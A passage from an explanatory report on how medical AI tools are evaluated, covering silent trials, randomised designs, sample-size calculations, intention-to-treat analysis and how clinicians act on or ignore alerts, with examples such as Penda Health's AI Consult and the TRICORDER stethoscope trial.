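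The original images were JPEGs, which discard fine detail to save space, while the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. Putting the PNGs through the original preparation steps did not help. When the team also saved the prepared images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC on the same 523 kidneys rose to 0.85.

Kwong and colleagues had used those kidneys to find the fault, so they needed new ones to test the repair. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran it silently on another 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91. A version without age and side had an AUROC of 0.92, so adding them had been unnecessary.

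The repaired model still raised many false alarms. At the chosen threshold, it caught 97% of obstructed kidneys but also flagged 46% of the others. Because few kidneys were obstructed, only about one in five flagged kidneys actually had an obstruction. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every subgroup that included obstructed kidneys, though the 100% figure for girls is based on only six cases. The true diagnoses are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, and that decision depends partly on the surgeon and the family.

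Doctors would presumably have noticed the original fault in live use, because the tool predicted surgery for every infant, but a drop from 0.90 to 0.75 would have been much harder to spot.

The team also used the silent period to ask families about the tool. Of the 44 who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others feared it would replace their conversations with the doctor.

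### What published silent trials leave out

Most published silent trials concentrate on accuracy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, screened 891 records from 2015 to 2025 and included 75 studies. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC, sensitivity or predictive values. Far fewer checked the model's output against what was actually wrong with the patients in that clinic, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. Human factors, such as whether staff could understand the output or fit it into their work, also got relatively little attention.

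Researchers who do not check patients directly can take their labels from existing records, as Epic did when it used billing codes for its first sepsis model.

Silent trials have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international group that includes several of the Toronto researchers, is trying to write some. It wants silent trials to cover costs, law, ethics and the way staff work, in addition to accuracy, and calls this broader version a translational trial. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, the group's leader, Melissa McCradden, who previously worked at the Toronto hospital, calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard", the stage at which a hospital finds out which models will not work.

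McCradden wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool. The Toronto case supports this, because no test at another hospital would have revealed a mismatch in Toronto's own image files. But small hospitals would struggle to comply. The Philadelphia unit, with about 96 patients at a time, needed three months to collect 99 events. A unit with ten similar patients would need more than two years to collect as many, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. A small hospital could still quickly check that the data arrive in the right format and that the number of alerts is manageable, and leave the estimate of accuracy to a group of hospitals working together.

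### Two silent trials of chest X-ray software

Two recent British studies ran versions of the same commercial software, made by Annalise, on far more patients. They differ mainly in how they determined the correct results.

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested whether the software could pick out normal X-rays, which radiologists could then leave until later. They ran it silently for 12 months on 63,083 adult X-rays at five hospital sites of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It classed 80% as abnormal and 20% as normal. Measured against the radiologists' reports, it had a sensitivity of 97% for abnormal X-rays and a specificity of 35%, so it wrongly classed about two-thirds of the normal ones as abnormal.

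A language program had labelled the X-rays normal or abnormal by reading the radiologists' reports. Where the software and the reports disagreed, experts reviewed cases and set aside 412 in which the language program had misread the report. They found 31 X-rays on which the software had missed something clinically significant. The figures imply that the software called about 750 X-rays normal that had been labelled abnormal. If all 412 misread reports were for these X-rays, more than half of the software's apparent misses were labelling errors.

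Storey and colleagues report a significant miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. But only the 12,422 X-rays that the software labelled normal would wait longer to be read, and among those the rate is 0.25%, or about one in 400. That may still be acceptable for a delay, but probably not if nobody were going to read the X-rays at all.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) used shadow mode to choose settings. The software can report 124 findings, and each hospital must decide which ones should move an X-ray up the queue. The researchers, at least one of whom worked for Annalise, ran the software on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested in Greater Manchester in summer 2024. They estimated sensitivity separately, from older X-rays of 1,282 patients with confirmed lung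 cancer.

| Findings that trigger priority | X-rays moved up | Sensitivity for visible lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 18 most strongly linked to cancer | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| 32 chosen with clinicians' advice | 21.6% | 95.9% |
| All 41 classed as high priority | 37.9% | 97.3% |

Going from 18 findings to 41 would catch about six or seven more of every 100 visible cancers, but it would more than triple the number of X-rays that radiologists have to read early. A silent trial lets a hospital make that choice before the tool changes the order in which X-rays are read.

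The study is weaker as a test of accuracy, because nobody followed the 13,802 patients to see who had cancer. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% had a cancer visible on the X-ray, and checked that specificity hardly changes if the true figure is 0.5% or 2%. But the positive predictive value with the 32 findings is 4.4% if 1% of patients have a visible cancer, about 2.2% if 0.5% do, and about 8.9% if 2% do. That range matters to a radiologist deciding how seriously to take the priority list. The sensitivity figures also leave out cancers for which the original report described no abnormality, so the study cannot show whether the software would find cancers that radiologists miss.

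### The limits of a test that nobody reacts to

One advantage of hiding the output is that an alert cannot prompt a doctor to order the tests that later make the alert count as correct. Such prompting was a concern in the study of Epic's second sepsis model.

Because clinicians don't see the tool's output in a silent trial, researchers can only project its effect on referrals and tests. They can count the alerts, but must guess how clinicians would respond to them. They could borrow a response rate from a live study elsewhere, but clinicians' reactions vary widely with the tool and the setting. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* therefore proposes following the silent phase with a small live pilot, one bed or unit at a time, with agreed responses to each alert and rules for stopping.

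Ordinary care can also make a good model look worse than it is. Suppose P-WIN flags a child at 2 a.m., and at 4 a.m. a nurse who hasn't seen the alert notices that the child is getting sicker. The team treats the child, who recovers without any of the four emergency measures. The alert counts as false, although the child was in danger.

A more basic difficulty is that a silent trial does not remove the selective labels problem. If a silent ECG model does not flag a patient, nobody may ever learn whether that patient's heart is weak. A flagged patient may also go untested, because clinicians do not see the flag.

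Some outcomes do not have this difficulty. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which a model predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay. The hospital records when every patient leaves, so the actual length of stay eventually became known for all 1,052 admissions.

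To estimate how many cases of a hidden condition a model misses, researchers can offer the confirming test to a random sample of unflagged patients. Suppose a model leaves 8,000 patients unflagged, 400 of them have an echocardiogram, and four turn out to have weak hearts. That suggests 80 missed cases among the 8,000, but because the estimate rests on only four cases, the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 200. Narrowing that range would take many more scans. The trial would also change care, because some patients would have a test they otherwise wouldn't.

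### What researchers owe a patient whom a hidden output flags

Suppose a silent model reads a head scan at six in the evening and estimates a 90% chance of bleeding. The radiologist will not get to the scan until morning. A researcher who happens to look at the log must decide whether to call the ward.

Philosophers discuss cases like this as a duty to rescue. *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* gives the usual conditions for this duty. Someone must face a high risk of serious harm that only immediate action by others can prevent. The rescuer must be part of the situation, able to help, at least as well placed to help as anyone else, and not have to give up anything equally important. The researcher with the head scan seems to meet all of these conditions. The case for acting on a P-WIN alert is much weaker, because only about 1 in 25 of its alerts came in the day before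 an event, and the patient already had intensive care staff close by.

The main argument for withholding warnings is that the trial is still testing whether they are right. If the Toronto researchers had passed on every warning, they would have told surgeons that every infant's kidney was obstructed. Passing on warnings also turns a silent trial into a live trial of an unproven tool. This argument is strong for a forecast, which nobody can check on the spot, but weak for a suspected bleed, which a radiologist can confirm or rule out in a few minutes by looking at the scan.

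Many trials avoid the dilemma because nobody sees the output in time to act on it. Bramley and colleagues, for example, looked at their tool's output only afterwards, with the patients' identities removed. That is reasonable for a tool that reorders X-rays radiologists will read anyway. But if a tool detects emergencies, researchers should have to defend a decision not to look at its output as it comes in.

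Little has been written about this exact problem, but similar ones have been discussed. Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*, ask when researchers who collect data passively and analyse it by machine must step in to protect a participant. In Nichol, Youssef and colleagues' *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, a panel of experts considered a trial in which software screens children with diabetes for eye disease. One expert thought it debatable whether researchers may simply count how many children with a positive result go on to see an eye doctor, or must make appointments for those who don't. Researchers running a silent trial have a greater responsibility, because their patients, unlike these families, don't know the result and so can't seek help themselves.

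Patients usually don't know about the trial either. The ethics board in Philadelphia waived consent, and the Manchester study counted as a service evaluation that needed no formal ethical approval. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that researchers should at least tell patients when an AI trial may affect decisions about their care. That would include a silent trial that passes on urgent warnings, but not a strictly silent one.

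Ideally, researchers would settle this in the protocol before the trial starts. They would list the few outputs that count as urgent, such as a suspected bleed with a very high score, and assign a clinician outside the treating team to check them within a set time. If that clinician confirmed the danger, the ward would be called. The researchers would then report those patients separately, because the call may have changed what happened to them.

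## Live studies: how the effect on care is measured

In a live study, researchers can measure responses to the software that they can only guess at in a silent trial. They still need a comparison group, because patients get better or worse for many reasons unrelated to the software.

### What each design can establish

The simplest design compares care before and after a clinic switches the tool on. One of the 11 primary care studies that Naye and colleagues reviewed compared about 16 months without the tool to about one month with it. If that month fell in flu season or followed a new doctor's arrival, any resulting change would look like an effect of the tool. Clinics may also buy a tool after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better even without the tool. Seven of the 11 studies did not randomise, and Naye and colleagues rated six of those at critical risk of bias.

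In a stepped rollout, every clinic eventually gets the tool, but in random order. For example, six clinics might start without it, with two switching it on every two months. The clinics still waiting show how care would have changed without the tool. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials that worked this way. In one, oncologists who saw predictions of which patients were likely to die had more conversations with patients about serious illness. In the other, a tool identified patients with an irregular heartbeat who were at high risk of stroke, but doctors did not prescribe more blood thinners.

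A trial that randomises from the start compares both groups over the same months, which removes most of the bias from other changes over time. Researchers still have to choose what to randomise.

| What researchers randomise | What the trial can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The effect of an alert on one patient's care | The same clinician treats both groups |
| Clinicians or teams | The effect of giving a clinician the tool, including what the clinician learns from it | Colleagues share advice and patients |
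| Clinics | The effect on a whole service | Few clinics, which may differ a lot |
| Days | The effect on something patients share, such as a queue | Staff remember on Tuesday what they learned on Monday |

EAGLE, the trial behind Anna Berg's alert, randomised teams of clinicians. LungIMPACT, a trial of software that reorders chest X-rays, randomised days.

### Contamination

Randomising individual patients is the most efficient choice unless clinicians learn from the tool. For example, a doctor might see an alert that a tired, breathless patient may need a heart scan. If she sees a similar patient from the comparison group an hour later, she may remember the alert and order the scan. This effect, called contamination, makes the two groups look more alike than they would if the comparison patients' doctors had never seen the tool.

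Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, found evidence of such learning at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, at several points during a visit. The clinician sees a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The share of visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% over the study among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared, or at least to write notes that drew fewer red alerts.

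If those clinicians had also treated the comparison patients, those patients would have benefited too. Suppose a tool cuts missed diagnoses from 20% to 10%, but the same doctors' new habits cut them to 15% in the comparison group. The trial would then measure a difference of 5 points instead of 10. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it, and the trial would still underestimate the tool's effect. Randomising clinicians or clinics rather than individual patients avoids most of this problem.

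### The design effect

Randomising in groups, or clusters, has its own cost. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so 90 patients of one clinician provide less information than 90 patients of 90 clinicians. Researchers multiply the sample size for individual randomisation by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per cluster. The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes that is due to differences between clusters.

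A later trial of AI Consult provides a worked example. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level. A standard formula gives the number of patients per group:

7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,315

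That makes about 4,630 patients in total. The researchers expected about 90 patients per clinician and assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies an ICC of 0.5 ÷ 89, or 0.0056. Multiplying 4,630 by 1.5 gives about 6,950, and allowing for the loss of 10% of patients raises this to about 7,700. They aimed for 9,000, which left some margin.

The table shows how the total, before any losses, depends on the assumptions. The ICC of 0.03 is the value assumed in *Community delivery of antiretroviral drugs*, a cluster-randomised trial in Tanzania.

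| Unit randomised | Patients per unit | ICC | Design effect | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | – | 1 | 4,630 |
| Clinician | 90 | 0.0056 | 1.5 | 6,950 |
| Clinician | 90 | 0.03 | 3.67 | 17,000 |
| Clinic | 580 | 0.0056 | 4.24 | 19,600 |

The last row would require 34 clinics, and Penda had 16. Recruiting more patients at each clinic would not have made up the difference, because a clinic of any size counts for at most 1 ÷ ICC independent patients, which is about 180 here. Sixteen clinics therefore could not provide the equivalent of 4,630 independent patients.

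### Why researchers compare everyone in each group

An intention-to-treat analysis compares patients by assigned group, whether or not clinicians used the tool on them. Comparing the patients on whom clinicians used the tool with the rest could bias the result, because clinicians don't choose those patients at random.

The invented trial below has 1,000 patients in each group and tests a tool that has no effect. Treatment fails in 10% of hard cases and 1% of simple ones. Clinicians open the tool for half of the hard cases but only an eighth of the simple ones.

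| | Hard cases | Simple cases | Treatment failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool group, tool opened | 100 | 100 | 11 of 200 (5.5%) |
| Tool group, tool not opened | 100 | 700 | 17 of 800 (2.1%) |
| Whole tool group | 200 | 800 | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |
| Comparison group | 200 | 800 | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |

Comparing the first two rows would suggest that the tool more than doubles the failure rate. The same error can also make a useless tool look effective. If clinicians skip the tool in emergencies, the patients they use it on will be healthier than average. This problem arises in TRICORDER, a British trial of an AI stethoscope that clinicians used on only some of their patients.

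A drawback of intention-to-treat analysis is that a good tool will have a small average effect across the whole group if clinicians use it on only one patient in ten. But a clinic deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know that average, because its own clinicians may ignore the tool just as often.

### Four levels of outcome

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, describes seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. AI Consult showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a whoosh. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

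Researchers could measure the effect of such an alert at four levels. The first is what the clinician does, such as listening to the heart. The second is tests and referrals, the third is diagnoses, and the fourth is health, meaning whether the boy lives longer or better because someone found the defect early. The earlier levels are quicker and cheaper to measure, but improvement at one level doesn't guarantee improvement at the next.

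A study in Kano, Nigeria, shows how the effect can differ from one level to another. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, asked 21 health workers at two clinics to draft a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and then revise the plan. A physician examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Because both plans were for the same patient, differences between patients could not distort the comparison.

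The health workers changed the tests in 33% of plans and the prescriptions in 54%. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. If the health worker misses a symptom, it won't be in the notes, so neither the model nor a doctor who reads only the notes can account for it. The revised plans dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but added tests for urinary infection and anaemia that also came back negative, and did not detect significantly more disease. The study could not measure the effect on patients' health because, for ethical reasons, the physicians' plans determined everyone's treatment.

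### The 2025 study of AI Consult

Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given AI Consult to half the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

After a month of getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They avoided one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. They also made 10% fewer errors in choosing tests, but that measure combines missing tests with unnecessary ones, so it does not show whether they ordered more tests or fewer.

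Encouragement from managers seems to have mattered. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, and clinicians left many red alerts unresolved. Penda then appointed peer champions, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues.

The error figures have the same weakness as the academic ratings in Nigeria, because the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and fuller notes may look like better care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

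Penda called patients eight days after their visits, but more than 60% did not answer. Of those who did, 3.8% in the tool group and 4.3% in the comparison group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The 2026 trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran a larger trial of AI Consult's effect on patients' health at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. Of these, 52 had AI Consult and 51 used the same record system without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients.

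Research staff who did not know which clinicians had the tool phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had a treatment failure. This was the main outcome, and it combined patients' health with errors in their care. It included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

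The panel also reviewed 2,000 sets of notes. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Outcomes that researchers could count changed much less.

| Level | Measure | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician action | Patients with a fever of 38°C or more who got antibiotics | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
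| Tests and referrals | Patients at risk of diabetes who had a test for it | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) |
| Tests and referrals | Eligible children referred to a nutritionist | 44 of 130 (34%) | 35 of 120 (29%) |
| Diagnoses | New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Health | Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
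| Health | Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In the trial plan, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), the researchers said they would examine whether the tool affected referrals for more advanced care. The main text of the published paper reports referrals only for malnourished children and tests only for a few conditions, so it does not show whether AI Consult increased or reduced testing and referral overall.

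Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have chosen cheaper drugs. They did this analysis after the trial, and the 4 cents does not cover software, training or support.

Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool, but the main analysis estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23% (95% confidence interval, 45% reduction to 8% increase). The results differ because the main analysis adjusts for differences between clinicians and clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, provided 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% of the comparison group. If failures were more common at clinics like that one, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted figure is probably the better estimate, but it depends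 on the statistical model. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures without mentioning that the raw rate was higher with the tool.

Agweyu and colleagues describe the analysis as intention-to-treat, but they left out 254 patients who saw more than one clinician from the same group. A strict intention-to-treat analysis would have kept them. These patients were split almost evenly between the two groups (130 and 124), so leaving them out probably made little difference.

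### No benefit, or too rare and too early to see

The trial can be read as evidence that AI Consult does not help patients. The groups hardly differed in the prescriptions, tests and diagnoses that the researchers counted, and the Nigerian study shows that better notes may not mean better care.

The other reading is that the tool helps but the trial could not show it. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients recover with little treatment, so better decisions may barely change their outcomes. The 2025 study supports this. Its figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the follow-up call were not feeling better.

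Some benefits would not have counted in the trial. If Njeri had missed the heart defect, the boy's cold would probably still have cleared up within 14 days, and the trial might well have counted the visit as a success. Good care can also look like failure. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Some patients may have gone elsewhere for antibiotics they did not need.

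The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. Agweyu and colleagues write that failures were rarer than expected, but the 2.0% rate in the comparison group is exactly what they had assumed. They were optimistic in assuming that the tool would halve that rate. By the same formula as before, detecting a 23% reduction in the odds would take about 40,000 patients and 440 clinicians. For rarer events such as admissions and deaths, they estimate that a trial would need over 100,000 patients. In Michigan Public's report, Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, says it would take about 139,000 to detect a meaningful difference.

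Contamination between the groups may have hidden part of any benefit. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians in the same clinic could have shared advice. The trial also began four days after the 2025 study ended, in mostly the same clinics, but they do not list this as a limitation. Unless Penda kept clinicians in their earlier groups, many in the comparison group had probably just spent weeks learning from AI Consult.

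The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. The argument that the outcome was too rare is stronger than the one that 14 days was too early. Longer follow-up would reveal a benefit only if the tool had changed something that takes time to matter, such as treatment for high blood pressure. Clinicians with the tool started that treatment in 23 patients, compared with 36 in the other group.

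### Why most AI trials report success

The AI Consult result is unusual among published trials. Han and colleagues found 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice up to late 2023, of which 70 (81%) had a favourable primary result. The tool was significantly better than the comparison in 65 of these, and no worse by more than an agreed margin in the other five. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) later classed 40 of 54 trials (74%) as positive.

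More than half of the trials in Han and colleagues' review had a primary endpoint related to diagnostic performance, such as how many polyps doctors found. These trials had favourable results less often than the rest (35 of 46, or 76%, compared with 35 of 40, or 88%), so their easier endpoints do not seem to explain the high success rate.

The meaning of a favourable result depends on the endpoint. Han and colleagues cite a review of 21 colonoscopy trials in which AI helped doctors find more polyps but did not significantly increase detection of advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to matter. A trial that counted all polyps would be a success even if the extra polyps would never have harmed anyone and patients had more tissue removed.

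Publication bias probably contributes too. Han and colleagues cite another review that found 627 registered trials of AI technology but could readily identify publications for only nine. Many of the others were probably still running, but researchers may have left some disappointing results unpublished. Most of the 86 trials were also small, with a median of 359 patients, and 63% took place at a single centre.

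Three sets of guidelines are meant to make such studies easier to judge. DECIDE-AI covers small, early live studies, in which researchers should report harms, malfunctions and how often clinicians followed or overrode the tool. SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI covers reports of finished trials. Under both, researchers should state the exact version of the model, how data reach it, what people do with its output and how they analyse its errors. Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI, naming the release of GPT-4o they used and publishing the instructions they gave it. In Han and colleagues' review, only 12 of the 63 trials published since the start of 2021 cited CONSORT-AI. These guidelines improve reporting, but a trial can follow them fully and still measure an outcome that matters little to patients.

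### Why a successful tool can look inaccurate

As in the earlier cardiac arrest example, a model can look less accurate after launch because clinicians prevent the events it predicts. Each prevented event counts as a false alarm, which lowers both sensitivity and positive predictive value. Suppose 50 patients would deteriorate without extra help, and the model flags 40 of them along with 60 who would have been fine.

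| | Alerts hidden | Nurses prevent half of the flagged events |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The model is the same in both columns. If nurses prevented all 40 flagged events, its sensitivity and positive predictive value would be zero. Retraining the model on these records would lead it to rate the patients it used to flag as fairly low risk, and the new version might stop flagging them.

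Tools that detect an existing condition, such as a weak heart, appear more sensitive than they are. An alert makes a scan more likely, so doctors find a larger share of the flagged cases than of the unflagged ones.

A study can run the model for the comparison group too, with its output hidden, to tell whether clinicians have improved or the model is simply flagging fewer problems. Penda did this in the 2025 study. By the end, about 20% of visits in the tool group finished with an unresolved red alert, compared with about 40% in the comparison group. Once every clinician has the tool, this comparison is no longer available. A hospital could preserve it by hiding the alerts for a small random share of patients, but this is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help.

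## How clinicians use, ignore and over-trust alerts

An alert changes care only if a clinician notices it, opens it, believes it, has time to deal with it and can order something useful in response. If clinicians got past each of the five steps 80% of the time, only about a third of alerts would lead to action (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Between the alert and the order

In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often clinicians act on an alert that interrupts them. At neurology clinics in Tennessee, a model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. At 596 visits where the risk was at least 2%, the software randomly showed either a pop-up window or a short notice in the patient's summary panel. Hovering over the notice opened the same window, so the two alerts offered the same prediction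 and advice and differed only in whether they interrupted the clinician. Clinicians chose to assess the patient's suicide risk at 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the notice.

Alerts are harder to open when they arrive outside the software clinicians work in. Clinicians at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, received alerts by email during EAGLE, the trial behind Anna Berg's alert. For *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 of these clinicians, from the five care teams that most often ordered an echocardiogram after an alert and the five that did so least. The patient's health record contained a fuller report, but clinicians rarely opened it, and some could not remember where to find it. Managers had explained the tool in meetings and emails, but most people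 had forgotten the explanation by the time the first alert came.

Clinicians were less likely to believe alerts after seeing a few that seemed pointless. One clinician received several about patients with known heart disease and "started almost disregarding" them. Those alerts may well have been correct, but they gave the doctor no new information. Another clinician was glad of an alert about a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed.

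How long an alert took to handle depended largely on when it arrived. If the patient was in the room, the clinician could order the scan immediately. But many results came between visits, and one clinician said each of these meant an extra half-hour phone call. Some clinicians also disliked calling patients without warning to say that a computer had flagged possible heart failure.

Even clinicians who had time might not know what to order. The alert suggested an echocardiogram, but they had no clear guidance on whether to repeat one if the patient had already had it. They worried about charging a patient several thousand dollars for a normal result, and about delaying scans for people who needed them more urgently. Some were unsure whether treatment would help a patient without symptoms, although Barry and colleagues suspect that these clinicians did not know the evidence.

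The alert also sometimes went to the wrong person. The system always emailed the patient's primary care clinician, even when an emergency doctor had ordered the ECG and cardiologists were already treating the patient. Primary care clinicians then had to work out whether the result was their responsibility.

The teams that ordered the most scans and those that ordered the fewest made much the same complaints, so these obstacles, though real, don't explain why some teams responded more than others.

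### Who acted on the Mayo alerts

Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, examined whether the characteristics of the 165 clinicians who received alerts in EAGLE explained how often they acted on them. They classed the 41 who most often ordered an echocardiogram when an alert suggested it as high adopters, and the other 124 as low adopters. High adopters were more often nurse practitioners or physician assistants than doctors, and more often worked in family medicine than internal medicine. Their patients tended to have less complicated health problems. According to the Mayo Clinic, which holds a patent on the algorithm, the clinicians' age, sex, years of experience and number of patients made no significant difference.

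Among patients with a positive AI result, high adopters diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 33.9% and low adopters in 16.9%. This is weaker evidence for the tool than it seems. Clinicians normally need an echocardiogram to make the diagnosis, so those who order more will almost inevitably make more diagnoses. The two groups also had different patients. The raw percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 2.5, but the published ratio is 1.62, presumably because the researchers adjusted for some of these differences.

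Low adopters may have had good reasons to decline the scans. One clinician in the interviews received an alert about a patient with end-stage liver failure, for whom a heart scan was not a priority. A doctor with many such patients should probably order fewer scans per alert. But a doctor with complicated patients also has less time, and may have overlooked some weak hearts that needed treatment. Without scans of the patients whose clinicians declined, nobody can tell how often clinicians had good reason to decline and how often they missed a weak heart.

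### Use that falls during a shift

Time pressure is worse in an emergency department. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a system that combines several large language models. The study covered 1,138 patients in two emergency units that ran side by side, only one of which had the tool. Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Bad advice is an unlikely reason, since expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs to be appropriate.

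The odds that a doctor would open the software fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. If a doctor opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift (odds of 1.5), the odds would fall to 1.5 × 0.72⁴ = 0.40 after four hours, or 29% of patients, and to 0.11 after eight hours, or 10%.

Yesil plausibly attributes the decline to fatigue, but the department may also have become busier as shifts went on, or doctors may have spent their last hours finishing with patients they had already assessed. The odds that doctors would use the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they seem to have saved it for cases where they expected it to be worth the effort.

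Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance. Yesil does not say that the researchers assigned patients to the units at random. Clinicians were also using the tool so little by the end that even a helpful tool might have had no visible effect on the average patient.

### TRICORDER: a tool that clinicians had to pick up

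The same difficulty affected a much larger trial. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 general practices in the United Kingdom. They gave 96 practices AI stethoscopes and training, while the other 109 continued as usual. During a heart examination, the device recorded 15 seconds of heart sounds and a simple ECG. Three algorithms then gave yes-or-no results for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, valve disease, and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke). Under the trial protocol, clinicians chose which patients to examine with the device.

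The main outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses over 12 months among everyone registered at the practices. In the intention-to-treat analysis, the rate with the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval, 0.86 to 1.02). The device did not shift heart failure diagnoses from hospital admissions to the community. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not rise significantly either.

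Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, from Imperial College London, which led the trial, reports 1,342 new cases among 701,933 patients in the stethoscope practices and 1,984 among 851,242 in the others. The raw ratio is 0.82, so the published 0.94 presumably reflects an adjustment for differences between the practices, but neither ratio is evidence of a benefit.

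Part of the explanation is that clinicians hardly used the device. The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each in a year, so at most 1.8% of registered patients had a recorded examination.

The device's effect on the practices' total number of heart failure diagnoses depends on how many of the examined patients would have been diagnosed anyway. The table is based on the assumptions that no patient was examined more than once, that the device multiplied diagnoses among the examined patients by 2.33, and that the practices would have had about 1,342 diagnoses without it.

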